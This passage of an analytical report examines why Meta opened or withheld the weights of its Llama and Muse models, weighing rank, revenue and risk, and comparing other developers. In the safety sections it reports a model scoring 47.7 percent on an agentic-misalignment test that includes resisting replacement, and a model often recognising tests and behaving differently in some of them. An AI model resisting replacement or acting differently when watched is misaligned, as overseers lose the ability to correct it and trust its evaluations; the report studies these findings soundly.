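| Closed Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Fits if Meta had caught up | Fits | Fits |
| Opened Muse Spark Open | No test | No test | Fits |
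| Closed Muse Ember | No test | No test | Contradicts in part |

#### Present rank

Meta has opened flagship models both when it was well behind the frontier (Llama 4) and when it was close to it (Llama 3.1 405B). It has also kept flagships closed in both positions (Muse Spark when well behind, Wonder Full when close). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Meta's current rank decides whether it opens a model.

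Someone who thinks Meta's openness depended on trailing the frontier could reply that the size of the gap matters. Perhaps Meta opens its best model when the gap is large and closes it when the gap is small. That would require Llama 3.1 405B to have trailed by more than Muse Spark did. No single index settles that, but Meta's leaders evidently believed the opposite. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Llama 3.1 competed with the best models, while Wang conceded in 2026 that Muse Spark was not in the same tier as the leading models. Their beliefs at the time matter more here than a later benchmark would. Zuckerberg may have been exaggerating, but he would have had to exaggerate a great deal for the size of the gap to explain Meta's decisions.

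Counting anything below first place as "behind" doesn't help. Meta has then been behind throughout, and it should have opened Wonder Full.

#### Expected rank

Meta closed its flagship while it was still behind, so its expectation of catching up explains the closed models better than its position at the time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented Muse Spark in April as the first step in a longer effort to build more powerful models, and Wang soon said he expected its successors to compete with the best.

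Llama 3.1 is the problem for the view that Meta's openness depended on trailing the frontier, because Zuckerberg released its weights while predicting that Llama would soon lead the industry. If we discount that prediction as advertising, we should also discount his optimistic statements about Muse. If we believe both, he made different decisions in 2024 and 2026 despite having similar expectations.

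We don't know what Zuckerberg privately expected when he approved Llama 2 or Llama 4. Meta had its own test results before releasing Llama 4 and may have known that it would not lead. The company still openly released the Llama 4 models, which could mean either that Zuckerberg was committed to openness or that Meta had little left to protect.

#### The particular model

Since April 2026, Meta has not published the weights of any model while it was the company's best. This is the strongest pattern in the record, and it holds for all four versions of Muse Spark at launch, Glimmer, the Wonder models and Muse Spark Open.

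The same rule fails for every Llama in the table. Llama 2, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick were each Meta's best released model when Meta opened their weights. Behemoth, which Meta scrapped, is not a real exception, because Meta never offered it as a closed product either.

So the rule describes a policy that Meta adopted after Llama 4. It can't have been the reason for the earlier openness, and it doesn't explain why Meta adopted the policy. Meta was behind both before and after the change, so a change in its rank is an unlikely cause. Meta's leadership, its plans to sell access and its ambition to overtake its rivals all changed in the same year.

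### Muse Ember, a weak model that Meta kept closed

Meta released another language model, Muse Ember, on 9 November. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) described it as suited to repetitive work, such as extracting information from documents or carrying out parts of a programming task. Developers could use it through Meta's API, but Meta did not announce a release of the weights.

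Ember scored 36, the same as Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The frontier had advanced by then, and Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index that week with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Ember was about 29 points behind, a wider gap than Muse Spark Open's, and was clearly not Meta's best model. If Meta opened every model that was not its best, it would have opened Ember.

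Ember, Meta's smallest Muse model, may nevertheless be more capable than Muse Spark Open, the best model Meta has ever given away. Ember scored 36 on version 5, and Mistral Large 4 scored 26. On the October version, Mistral Large 4 was only one point below Meta's figure for Muse Spark Open. This comparison through a single model is rough, but it suggests that Muse Spark Open would score well below 36 on version 5.

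Glimmer is a useful comparison with Ember because Meta trained both small models with the help of larger closed ones. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported that Meta used the Muse Spark series for Glimmer, and Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* reported that it used Wonder Full for Ember. Meta released Glimmer's weights and did not sell access to the model at launch, but it sells access to Ember and has not released the weights. The revenue explanation predicts this difference, while Meta's rank does not. Danger is a less obvious reason to withhold a small model with a middling score, although a benchmark average can hide a specific dangerous skill.

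Meta also sells access to the basic Wonder and Muse Spark 1.3 but has opened neither. Wonder has been weaker than Wonder Full since the day Meta launched them both, and Muse Spark 1.3 stopped being Meta's best model that same day. It is more accurate to say that, in recent practice, Meta never opens its best model and opens some of the others.

### Nine models and perhaps two decisions

The nine rows in the release table reflect perhaps two independent decisions. Zuckerberg chose open release for Llama in 2023 and largely repeated that decision until 2025. Meta then planned a closed flagship, and most of the Muse releases follow from that plan. With so few decisions, almost anything that changed between them could explain the difference. Zuckerberg also had the final say throughout, so he may have changed his mind for reasons that wouldn't show up in any index.

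The evidence is still more useful for ruling out explanations than for choosing among those that remain. Meta released several closed flagship models that trailed the frontier, and even one would show that trailing does not guarantee openness. The evidence that Meta would open a model at the frontier is much weaker, because it rests on Llama 3.1 405B, which came close but did not set a record.

Unlike an open release, a closed one can also be reversed. Muse Spark 1.2 was closed for ten weeks before Meta published a version of its weights. Meta could do the same with Ember, which would remove the main exception to the rule about weaker models. It could also open Wonder after replacing it with a larger model. If Meta opened Wonder while still earning substantial revenue from it, the revenue explanation would be hard to defend. If it kept Wonder closed long after better free models had appeared,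 neither Wonder's rank nor the value of Meta's lead would convincingly explain the decision.

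## Meta's risk thresholds and whether danger explains the closed releases

Alexandr Wang said Meta kept Muse Spark closed because the model had set off internal warnings about biological risk. Outsiders can partly check this explanation, because Meta has had written rules for such cases since February 2025 and publishes safety reports on its main models. If danger explains the closed releases, the closed models should have reached risk levels that the open ones did not, or should have been harder to make safe once anyone could download them.

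### The Frontier AI Framework of 2025

Meta (2025) wrote its first rules, the Frontier AI Framework, in line with voluntary commitments it had signed in May 2024. The framework covered two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In each area, Meta listed outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected company network or a small group with modest skills making a known biological weapon. It then described scenarios that could lead to each outcome and asked how much a model would help someone carry them out.

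Meta would place each model at one of three risk levels. A "moderate" model gave no significant help, and Meta could release it. A "high" model gave significant help but not enough to carry out a whole scenario, and Meta would restrict it to a core research team and try to reduce the risk to moderate. A "critical" model enabled a scenario that would not happen without it, and Meta would stop developing the model if it could not reduce that risk. Meta wrote that the science of testing was too immature to define the levels numerically, and left the judgement to senior staff.

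Meta's 2025 rules were easier for a trailing company to satisfy. They covered only models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones, so on a strict reading Meta did not have to apply them to a model that was well behind. An outcome also counted only if nobody could already bring it about with existing tools, which could include other companies' models. A trailing company could therefore argue that its release added nothing to what the leader's model already made possible. Because trailing was itself a reason to consider an open release safe, the trailing and risk explanations are hard to tell apart for that period.

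Meta also wrote in the framework that it intended to keep releasing models openly. It set no stricter threshold for open weights than for hosted models, although it promised to consider how it planned to release a model when testing it.

### Version 2, published with Muse Spark

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced those rules on 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out. Meta added a third risk area, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

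The new levels are easier to reach, but their consequences are milder. A model is now "high" if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning it would be a material factor. Meta changed the instruction for a high model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for a critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations". In both cases Meta must first reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This is a smaller change than the new wording implies, because Meta was also supposed to work on reducing the risk of a high model under the 2025 rules. But Meta made the change one day before launching Muse Spark, which it had rated high. The timing looks convenient, although the old rules might not have applied to Muse Spark, since it trailed the leading models.

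Meta also made its assessment of danger depend less on how its models rank against other companies' models. Version 2 covers any model that is likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's own earlier models, even if it trails competitors. It also covers any model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Meta now decides whether an outcome is new by asking what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a danger still counts even if a rival's model already poses it. Meta's definition of an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people, still keeps some of the old comparison by allowing the control group to use existing AI models.

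Version 2 sets some numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, Meta first gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. A model that solves fewer than 75 percent in every category is rated moderate risk or lower. One that solves at least 75 percent in any category is provisionally rated high risk, and Meta will not deploy it before running harder tests. The model keeps the high rating if, for example, it can break into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

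In Meta's example for biological weapons, a model above the moderate level must refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40 percent when the requests use typical tricks for getting round safeguards. The second threshold is low, since a model could meet it while giving unsafe answers to three out of five disguised requests. Meta says it may raise the requirements for more capable models or riskier kinds of release.

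Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the same levels as standards for open, API and closed releases. But Meta must test a model harder before publishing its weights, so a model that passes for hosting could still fail for open release. If Meta plans to host the model, it considers attackers who can only send requests, including requests designed to trick the model. If Meta plans to publish the weights, it must also consider attackers who can retrain the model. Its testers then have to train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable an attacker could make it.

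Meta does not have to release a model that passes, because the framework allows final decisions to take other factors into account. It can therefore follow the rules and still keep a safe model closed in order to sell it. Wang, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk decide which risk level a model has reached, and either of them can approve its deployment. Wang also runs the group that builds the models, so he is judging his own group's work.

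### The Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework

By October 2026 Meta was citing a framework with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says that Meta trains, evaluates and releases its most capable models according to this framework. Three days later Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the framework's thresholds for release. Neither announcement describes those thresholds or mentions the independent directors who were to review releases under Zuckerberg's August plan.

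The new framework probably resembles version 2. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) summarised the Muse Wonder model card, a short document about the model's uses, limits and tests. In the card, Meta assessed the same three risk areas and again used the terms "high" and "moderate or lower". Meta also acknowledged that open weights need separate consideration, and said it had therefore given Muse Spark Open extra safety training.

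### What Meta found in Muse Spark

When Muse Spark came out, Meta said it remained within safe margins in every risk area tested, according to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026). But Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, shows that Meta had assessed the model's chemical and biological weapons risk as high without safeguards, and as moderate or lower only with them. Both statements can be true if the first described the model as Meta was running it, with safeguards. Someone who read only the first, though, could have concluded that the model's risks gave Meta no reason to keep the weights private.

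Muse Spark trailed the leading models overall but was about level with them in parts of biology. On VCT, a test of practical virology, it scored 49.7, compared with 49.5 for GPT-5.4 and 46.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was weaker at using biological design software, where it scored 46.2 and the other two scored 58.5 and 59.5. Meta concluded that it could not rule out that a public release without safeguards would materially help someone carry out one of its scenarios. That is a weaker finding than showing that the model could help someone make a weapon. Still, a model can be well behind the frontier on a general index and close to it in a dangerous subject, so the risk explanation does not depend on Meta having caught up.

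Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower. The model solved 65.4 percent of the hacking challenges in Cybench on the first attempt, compared with 93.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly the same set. It scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten longer attacks. Meta found that the model fell well short of automating the attacks described in the framework.

Meta gave the same rating for loss of control, partly because Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden goal while doing its assigned task. However, Muse Spark scored 47.7 percent on a test of agentic misalignment, which includes behaviour such as resisting replacement. Version 2 gives 50 percent as an example of the highest acceptable score. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

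### Ratings for the later models

In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the same risk levels to a mode in which several agents work on a problem together. The next month, in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, Meta could no longer rule out that the version it offered outside developers through an API posed a high cybersecurity risk without safeguards. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card for the small model whose weights Meta released in August, gave ratings of moderate or lower in all three areas, though Meta only inferred those for cybersecurity and loss of control.

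The table shows Meta's ratings before safeguards, except where it says otherwise.

| Model | Weights | Chemical and biological | Cybersecurity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Closed | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | High not ruled out | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Glimmer | Open | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower, inferred | Moderate or lower, inferred |
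| Muse Wonder | Closed | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower with safeguards | Moderate or lower with safeguards |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | Met the thresholds for release | Met the thresholds for release | Met the thresholds for release |

Glimmer's release is the best evidence for the risk explanation. Meta gave the model a lower biological risk rating than Muse Spark and published its weights immediately. But Glimmer was a small model that Meta was not selling at launch, so the revenue explanation also predicts an open release.

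The last row contains only Meta's overall verdict, because Meta gave no safety scores in its announcement of Muse Spark Open. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be available soon, as it had said earlier about Wonder.

The delay matters more for Muse Spark Open because Meta cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Muse Spark's report came out 20 days after launch, but Meta could have changed the hosted model if outsiders had found a serious mistake in the report. Version 2 requires only that Meta publish a report "in a timely manner" in connection with a release, so a short delay would not clearly break that rule.

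### How much outsiders have checked

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined Muse Spark independently and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. Such a model might behave better in tests than in use. Meta investigated and found signs of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities. If the problem is worse than Meta found, Meta's low risk ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control are less reliable. The high biological risk rating is more reliable, because a model that hid its abilities would have looked safer.

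Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* described another outside test. Irregular, a security company that had started working with Meta, ran Muse Spark on CyScenarioBench and a set of shorter hacking tasks. A separate team of human testers found a few ways around the model's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI assistant before launch.

University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes a benchmark of 5,874 scenarios in cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading itself). The benchmark tests whether a model chooses a dangerous tool when under pressure, such as from limited resources. Muse Spark was less inclined to do so than the leading models. Meta ran the test itself, using a method developed outside the company.

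None of these tests measured how much Muse Spark could help someone make a biological weapon, so the rating that matters most to the risk explanation depends on Meta's word. Meta had a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger if it wanted an excuse to withhold the weights, but it also had a reason to understate it, since it was about to offer the model to the public. Publishing the report three weeks after the claim about safe margins was awkward for Meta, which makes the high rating somewhat more credible.

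For Wonder and Muse Spark Open, Meta named no outside safety tester in its announcements.

### Safeguards that stay on Meta's computers

Muse Spark could be safe enough for the public to use without being safe enough to publish, because much of its safety depended on the service around it. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also set up systems to detect and deter persistent misuse and to watch for suspicious behaviour over long periods. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals from a downloaded copy, and Meta's monitoring would not cover that copy.

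Muse Spark refused or safely answered 98.0 percent of the requests in BioTIER, well above the required 80 percent and GPT-5.4's 75.4 percent. But Meta tested the deployed system, with its additional protections in place, so the score does not show how a retrained copy of the weights would respond.

Meta could therefore reasonably host a model without publishing its weights. By that reasoning, a moderate rating for the hosted Muse Spark is not evidence that Meta invented the danger. The same is true of Wonder, which Meta assessed as having moderate or lower remaining risk with protections in place.

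### Whether danger explains April 2026

Meta's own rules gave it a reason to hesitate over publishing Muse Spark, and Wang's explanation is consistent with the company's safety report. But the rules did not require Meta to keep the weights private. It could have published them if it had found safeguards that withstood retraining. The safety report assessed Muse Spark inside the Meta AI assistant, so it supports the decision to host the model but does not establish that Meta tried and failed to make an open version safe.

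Meta's data also suggest that publishing the weights might have added only a little danger. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on bottlenecks, the difficult steps that can stop an attacker. One of the open models scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, and both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark was ahead on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3. People could already download a model that was about as helpful with most of these tasks. That would have been a good argument for release under the 2025 rules, but it carries less weight under version 2 because Meta no longer treats help from other AI models as part of the baseline.

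Wang's group was also discussing a closed model in July 2025, before any warnings. The warnings may therefore explain why Meta held back this model, but not why it originally planned a closed one.

### Whether danger explains October 2026

Wonder reached the high level in Meta's assessment of chemical and biological risk, or at least Meta could not rule that out. The same was probably true of Muse Spark Open before Meta added safeguards. It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which is stronger than the two earlier main versions, and Meta had been unable to rule out high risk for either of those. Danger alone therefore probably doesn't explain why Meta closed Wonder and opened Muse Spark Open.

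Meta must then have found safeguards that it considered good enough for open weights. The extra safety training may have made dangerous knowledge hard to recover, even for someone who retrains the model. That would be an important result, and Meta could demonstrate it by trying to retrain the model on dangerous subjects and publishing the scores. Nathan Lambert's estimate that the safety training lowered the model's score on a general index by only about one point is consistent with this, since a model can lose some knowledge of pathogens without becoming worse at programming.

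Meta may instead have mainly taught the model to refuse more often. Attackers could undo that with further training, and on the day of the release PyTorch announced support for two methods of it, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such tools are normal for an open model and useful to honest developers, but they make it harder to rely on refusals. If refusals were enough to make Muse Spark Open acceptable, Meta would need another reason to think they would not be enough for Wonder.

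Wonder may be more dangerous. "High" covers a wide range, and safeguards that are enough for a model near the bottom of it may not be enough for a stronger one. Meta has a plausible safety argument, but neither its launch announcement nor Help Net Security's summary of the model card mentions a test of Wonder against people who could retrain it. Without such a test, Wonder's rating as a hosted model cannot show whether an open release would have failed.

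The ten-week wait before Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 is similarly ambiguous, because it gave Meta time both to do the extra safety training and to finish Wonder. Wang's reasons for keeping Meta's most advanced technology closed include performance, which has nothing to do with danger, as well as security.

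## Whether other developers also open only trailing models

Meta's decisions are too few to separate the effect of its rank from everything else that changed, but other developers have faced the same choice at many ranks. If companies generally open models only while they trail, the leaders should keep their best models closed, and a company that catches up should stop opening its best models.

The leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all keep their best models closed, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (August 2026). Companies that trail them are divided. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and several others publish their strongest models, while Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, has kept most of its flagships closed since September 2025.

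### Leaders that open weaker models

OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) put the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, nearly level with o4-mini, one of the company's closed models. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester quoted in Willison (2025), rated gpt-oss-120b slightly lower, ahead of the older o3-mini but behind o4-mini and o3. OpenAI therefore released the weights of a model weaker than two it already offered.

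At first, gpt-oss-120b trailed the best open-weight models too. Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) gave it 58 points and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B 64. Three months later, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) gave gpt-oss-120b 61 and the same Qwen model 57. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI released the best open-weight model of that summer, but it certainly did not release the weights of its own best model.

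Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released gpt-oss without leaking the intellectual property behind its closed models. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the magazine that a company in OpenAI's position wants to be useful to the public while minimising risk to its business. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open follows the same logic.

Google has a similar division between Gemini, which is closed, and Gemma, a family of smaller open-weight models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Chinese developers made all of the top ten open-weight models that April, and Gemma 4 31B was one of the two best from developers elsewhere. Google's closed models were also behind at the time, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scoring 57 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 60. Google still kept Gemini's weights private, as Meta did with Muse Spark when it was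 trailing.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has opened a model after replacing it. It published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it already had Grok 4 on the market.

Nvidia has a different reason to give models away. It sells the chips that models run on, so free models could help it sell more chips wherever those models ranked. In October 2026 it released more open models for businesses to run on their own servers, and PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported that the payments company Ramp and the accounting firm EY were already adapting Nvidia's models to financial documents. But Nvidia has not had a leading model to give away. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 26 that month, less than half the score of the best closed model, so its releases fit the idea that developers open only trailing models as well as they fit its interest in selling chips.

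### Developers that open their best models

Each developer in the next table published its strongest general model. Both scores in a row come from the same version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but scores in different rows may not be comparable.

| Developer | Open-weight model | Date of comparison | Score | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 54 | 60 (GPT-5.5) | 6 |
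| Xiaomi | MiMo V2.5 Pro | April 2026 | 54 | 60 (GPT-5.5) | 6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 52 | 60 (GPT-5.5) | 8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 57 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 26 | 57 or more (GPT-6 Astra scored 57) | At least 31 |

Every model in the table trailed the frontier, which is consistent with the claim that companies open models only while they are behind. The version of this claim that best fits Meta's recent releases is that a company opens only models that are no longer its best. That version is wrong as a general rule, because each developer in the table opened its best model.

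Kimi K3 came closest to the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when Moonshot was selling access and had only promised to publish the weights. Artificial Analysis now lists the weights as available on Hugging Face. K3 was 6 points ahead of the next best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. In Habibi's economic model, such a lead is a reason to close a model and charge for it. Meta kept Muse Spark 1.3 closed with a lead of one point.

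Z.ai and Xiaomi have both released open-weight models for more than one generation. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5, nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on the index, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Xiaomi followed MiMo V2.5 Pro with another open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The newer model ranked 11th for code and 26th for general text in Arena's mid-October rankings, which are based on users' votes between anonymous answers, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

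Mistral, a French company, has become more open since 2025, although it remains far behind the frontier. When it launched Mistral Medium 3 without open weights in May 2025, it claimed the model was much better than Llama 4 Maverick and hinted that it would open something larger, as Willison (2025) noticed at the time. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3, which it called "our most capable model to date", under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, about three weeks after offering a preview through its API. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral itself ranks Chinese open models ahead of this one, and anyone who wants to sell access to it needs a separate commercial licence.

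Mistral trailed the frontier both when it closed Medium 3 and when it opened Large 3, so its rank at the time can't explain the different choices. It moved from closed to open, the opposite of Meta's change, and its rank shifted about as little as Meta's did.

### DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek's R1 is the hardest case for the view that developers open only trailing models, because it arguably matched the best model anyone could use. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025), it appeared only four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. *Beyond the Binary* calls the two models comparable. If they were, DeepSeek opened its best model after catching up with the frontier.

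OpenAI had still shown what a reasoning model could do before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 reached a known level of capability without extending it. Later tests also placed DeepSeek well behind the best closed model. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in April 2026, the best open-weight model of spring 2025 was DeepSeek's March update of V3, with 22 points, while the best closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 35. R1 was already available by then, so it presumably scored no more than 22. But Artificial Analysis chose the tests behind those scores about a year after R1's release, partly to measure long tasks with software tools. DeepSeek's managers could only have judged R1 by the tests of January 2025, on which it looked much closer to the leaders.

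DeepSeek's release of R1 fits poorly with Habibi's version of the trailing explanation, whichever tests one uses. R1's strongest free competitor was DeepSeek's own V3, released a month earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that V3 only reached the level of Claude 3 Opus, a closed model almost ten months older. DeepSeek therefore had a reasoning model well ahead of anything people could download, and it published the weights even though customers would probably have paid for exclusive access.

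DeepSeek may have expected its lead to be brief, and OpenAI and Anthropic did release much stronger models within months. Its expected rank, rather than its rank at the time, could therefore explain the open release. But a company that expects to be overtaken also has a reason to sell its model while it still leads.

### No open-weight model has led overall

*How far behind is open-source AI?* found that 23 of the 324 open models it tracked had beaten all earlier open models on the Artificial Analysis index. In every case, a closed model had reached the same score first, and the shortest gap was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 came out after these figures were compiled, and it also failed to take first place. On this index, then, no developer has released the weights of the most capable model in the world at the time.

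Open-weight models have led on narrower tasks. In November 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 percent on a simulation of customer service for a telecoms company, the highest result Artificial Analysis had measured. Kimi K3 later took first place on a test of automating work across business software, with 53 percent. In blind comparisons of code for the visible parts of websites, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). By mid-October K3 had fallen to 14th in Arena's front-end ranking. But businesses pay for this kind of work, and Moonshot still released K3's weights instead of keeping them private to protect its position.

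GPT-2 is an older exception. It led the field when OpenAI opened it in 2019, but few people were paying for access to language models then, so OpenAI gave up far less revenue than it would by opening its leading model today.

The absence of a recent exception is weaker evidence for the trailing explanation than it seems, because few companies have held first place. In 2026 the models at the top of the index came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies that sell access to their models. If all three have commercial or safety reasons to stay closed, they would have kept those models closed even in third place, as Google did in April 2026.

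### Alibaba's changes of policy

Alibaba is the clearest example of a Chinese developer that became more closed as it advanced. It began publishing Qwen weights in 2023, and in the summer of 2025 Qwen3 235B was among the best open-weight models. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates the change to that September, when Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, its first major model without open weights. Alibaba then closed its video models too. It had released WAN 2.1 and 2.2 openly, but it offered WAN 2.5 and its successors only through its cloud. In the spring of 2026 it launched three closed models in three days and said it would keep opening models in "developer-friendly sizes".

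Alibaba stopped opening its flagship model before it reached the frontier. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis ranked only one closed model, GPT-5, above the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, which implies that Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max ranked below an open model. By January 2026 Qwen models had been downloaded more than a billion times, and Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. Alibaba therefore had more reason than any other developer to hope that its open models would become a standard, which suggests that this hope isn't enough to keep a company's flagship open.

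Jordamøn attributes the closures to Alibaba's cloud business, which has a target of $100 billion in revenue within five years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run small Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing for larger jobs. On that view, the free models attract customers for Alibaba's paid services, which include the closed models.

In July 2026 Alibaba appeared to change its mind. The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the company launched a preview of Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July, three days after news of Kimi K3, and promised to publish the weights soon. Alibaba claimed the model was second only to Claude Fable 5. By August The Straits Times listed it among the leading open-weight models, which suggests Alibaba had published the weights as promised.

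On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, its most capable model so far, without publishing the weights. It promised only smaller open models from the same series, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

These changes don't follow Alibaba's rank. It kept Qwen3-Max closed while clearly behind, promised in July to open Qwen3.8-Max when it claimed second place, and kept Qwen4-Max closed in November when it again claimed to rival the leaders. The July promise may have been a response to Moonshot, since a customer who could soon download Kimi K3 had less reason to commit to a closed Qwen model. But that doesn't explain why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed when an even better Kimi model was already free.

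### Moonshot and Alibaba in November 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest counterexample to the idea that companies close their models as they approach the frontier, and Qwen4-Max is the strongest case for it. Their developers made opposite decisions within two weeks of each other, although the models looked similar in many respects.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Moonshot, a start-up | Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company |
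| Paid access began | 23 October | 16 November |
| Weights | Published 4 November | Withheld, smaller models promised |
| Total parameters | About 2.8 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $2 and $10 | $1.50 and $4.50 |
| DeepSWE v1.1, a programming test | 75.5 | 75.7 |

The companies reported the programming scores themselves. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) lists a score of 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same test and cautions that nobody had independently verified Alibaba's results.

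K3.1 Pro's rank varies widely between tests. By Moonshot's figures, it scored 70.0 on a set of very hard academic questions when it could use tools, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 67.7. On Program Bench it scored 31.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 65.0. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that an independent ranking of how well models carry out long tasks for real users, based on more than 17,500 sessions with K3.1 Pro, put it first among open-weight models and 13th overall. Moonshot was still behind, so K3.1 Pro can arguably be counted as a trailing model, which would fit the view that developers open only models that trail. But that view then doesn't easily explain why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max, which had no clear lead over K3.1 Pro.

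Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful to attackers. The published model solved 81 percent of the problems in Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the restrictions. Moonshot therefore restricted one dangerous skill, as the risk explanation predicts, but did not withhold the whole model. Alibaba also strengthened its security measures after incidents that raised concern about open-weight models and hacking, but it does not appear to have given danger as its reason for withholding Qwen4-Max.

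### What varies along with rank

Of these companies, the three that have recently led the index all keep their flagships closed, and those that regularly open theirs all trail. Habibi found a similar pattern in older data, which miss most of the Chinese releases. The pattern does not show that rank causes companies to open or close their flagships, because the leaders and the followers also differ in where they are based, what they sell and how many chips they can get.

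Most of the developers that open their best models are Chinese, and The Indian Express describes openness as a defining feature of China's AI strategy. If Chinese companies also happen to trail American ones, a national preference for open models could on its own produce the association between trailing and openness. Chinese developers may also have a commercial reason to open their models. Several people told Understanding AI that their organisations could not use Qwen or other Chinese open models because of branding or compliance rules. Companies that distrust a Chinese model running on their own servers are unlikely to send their data to one running in China, so a Chinese developer that closes its model may gain fewer foreign customers than an American one would. But Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max despite facing the same policy and distrust, and Mistral opened its best model although it is a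 French company.

The revenue explanation is hard to reconcile with Moonshot, which sells access to the models it gives away. Moonshot keeps some of that revenue because it had exclusive use of K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights, and because its licence requires any company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to reach an agreement before selling the model as a service. Those licence terms resemble Meta's for Muse Spark Open. They reduce what Moonshot loses by publishing, but they can't prevent a large company from downloading the model for its own use instead of paying for access.

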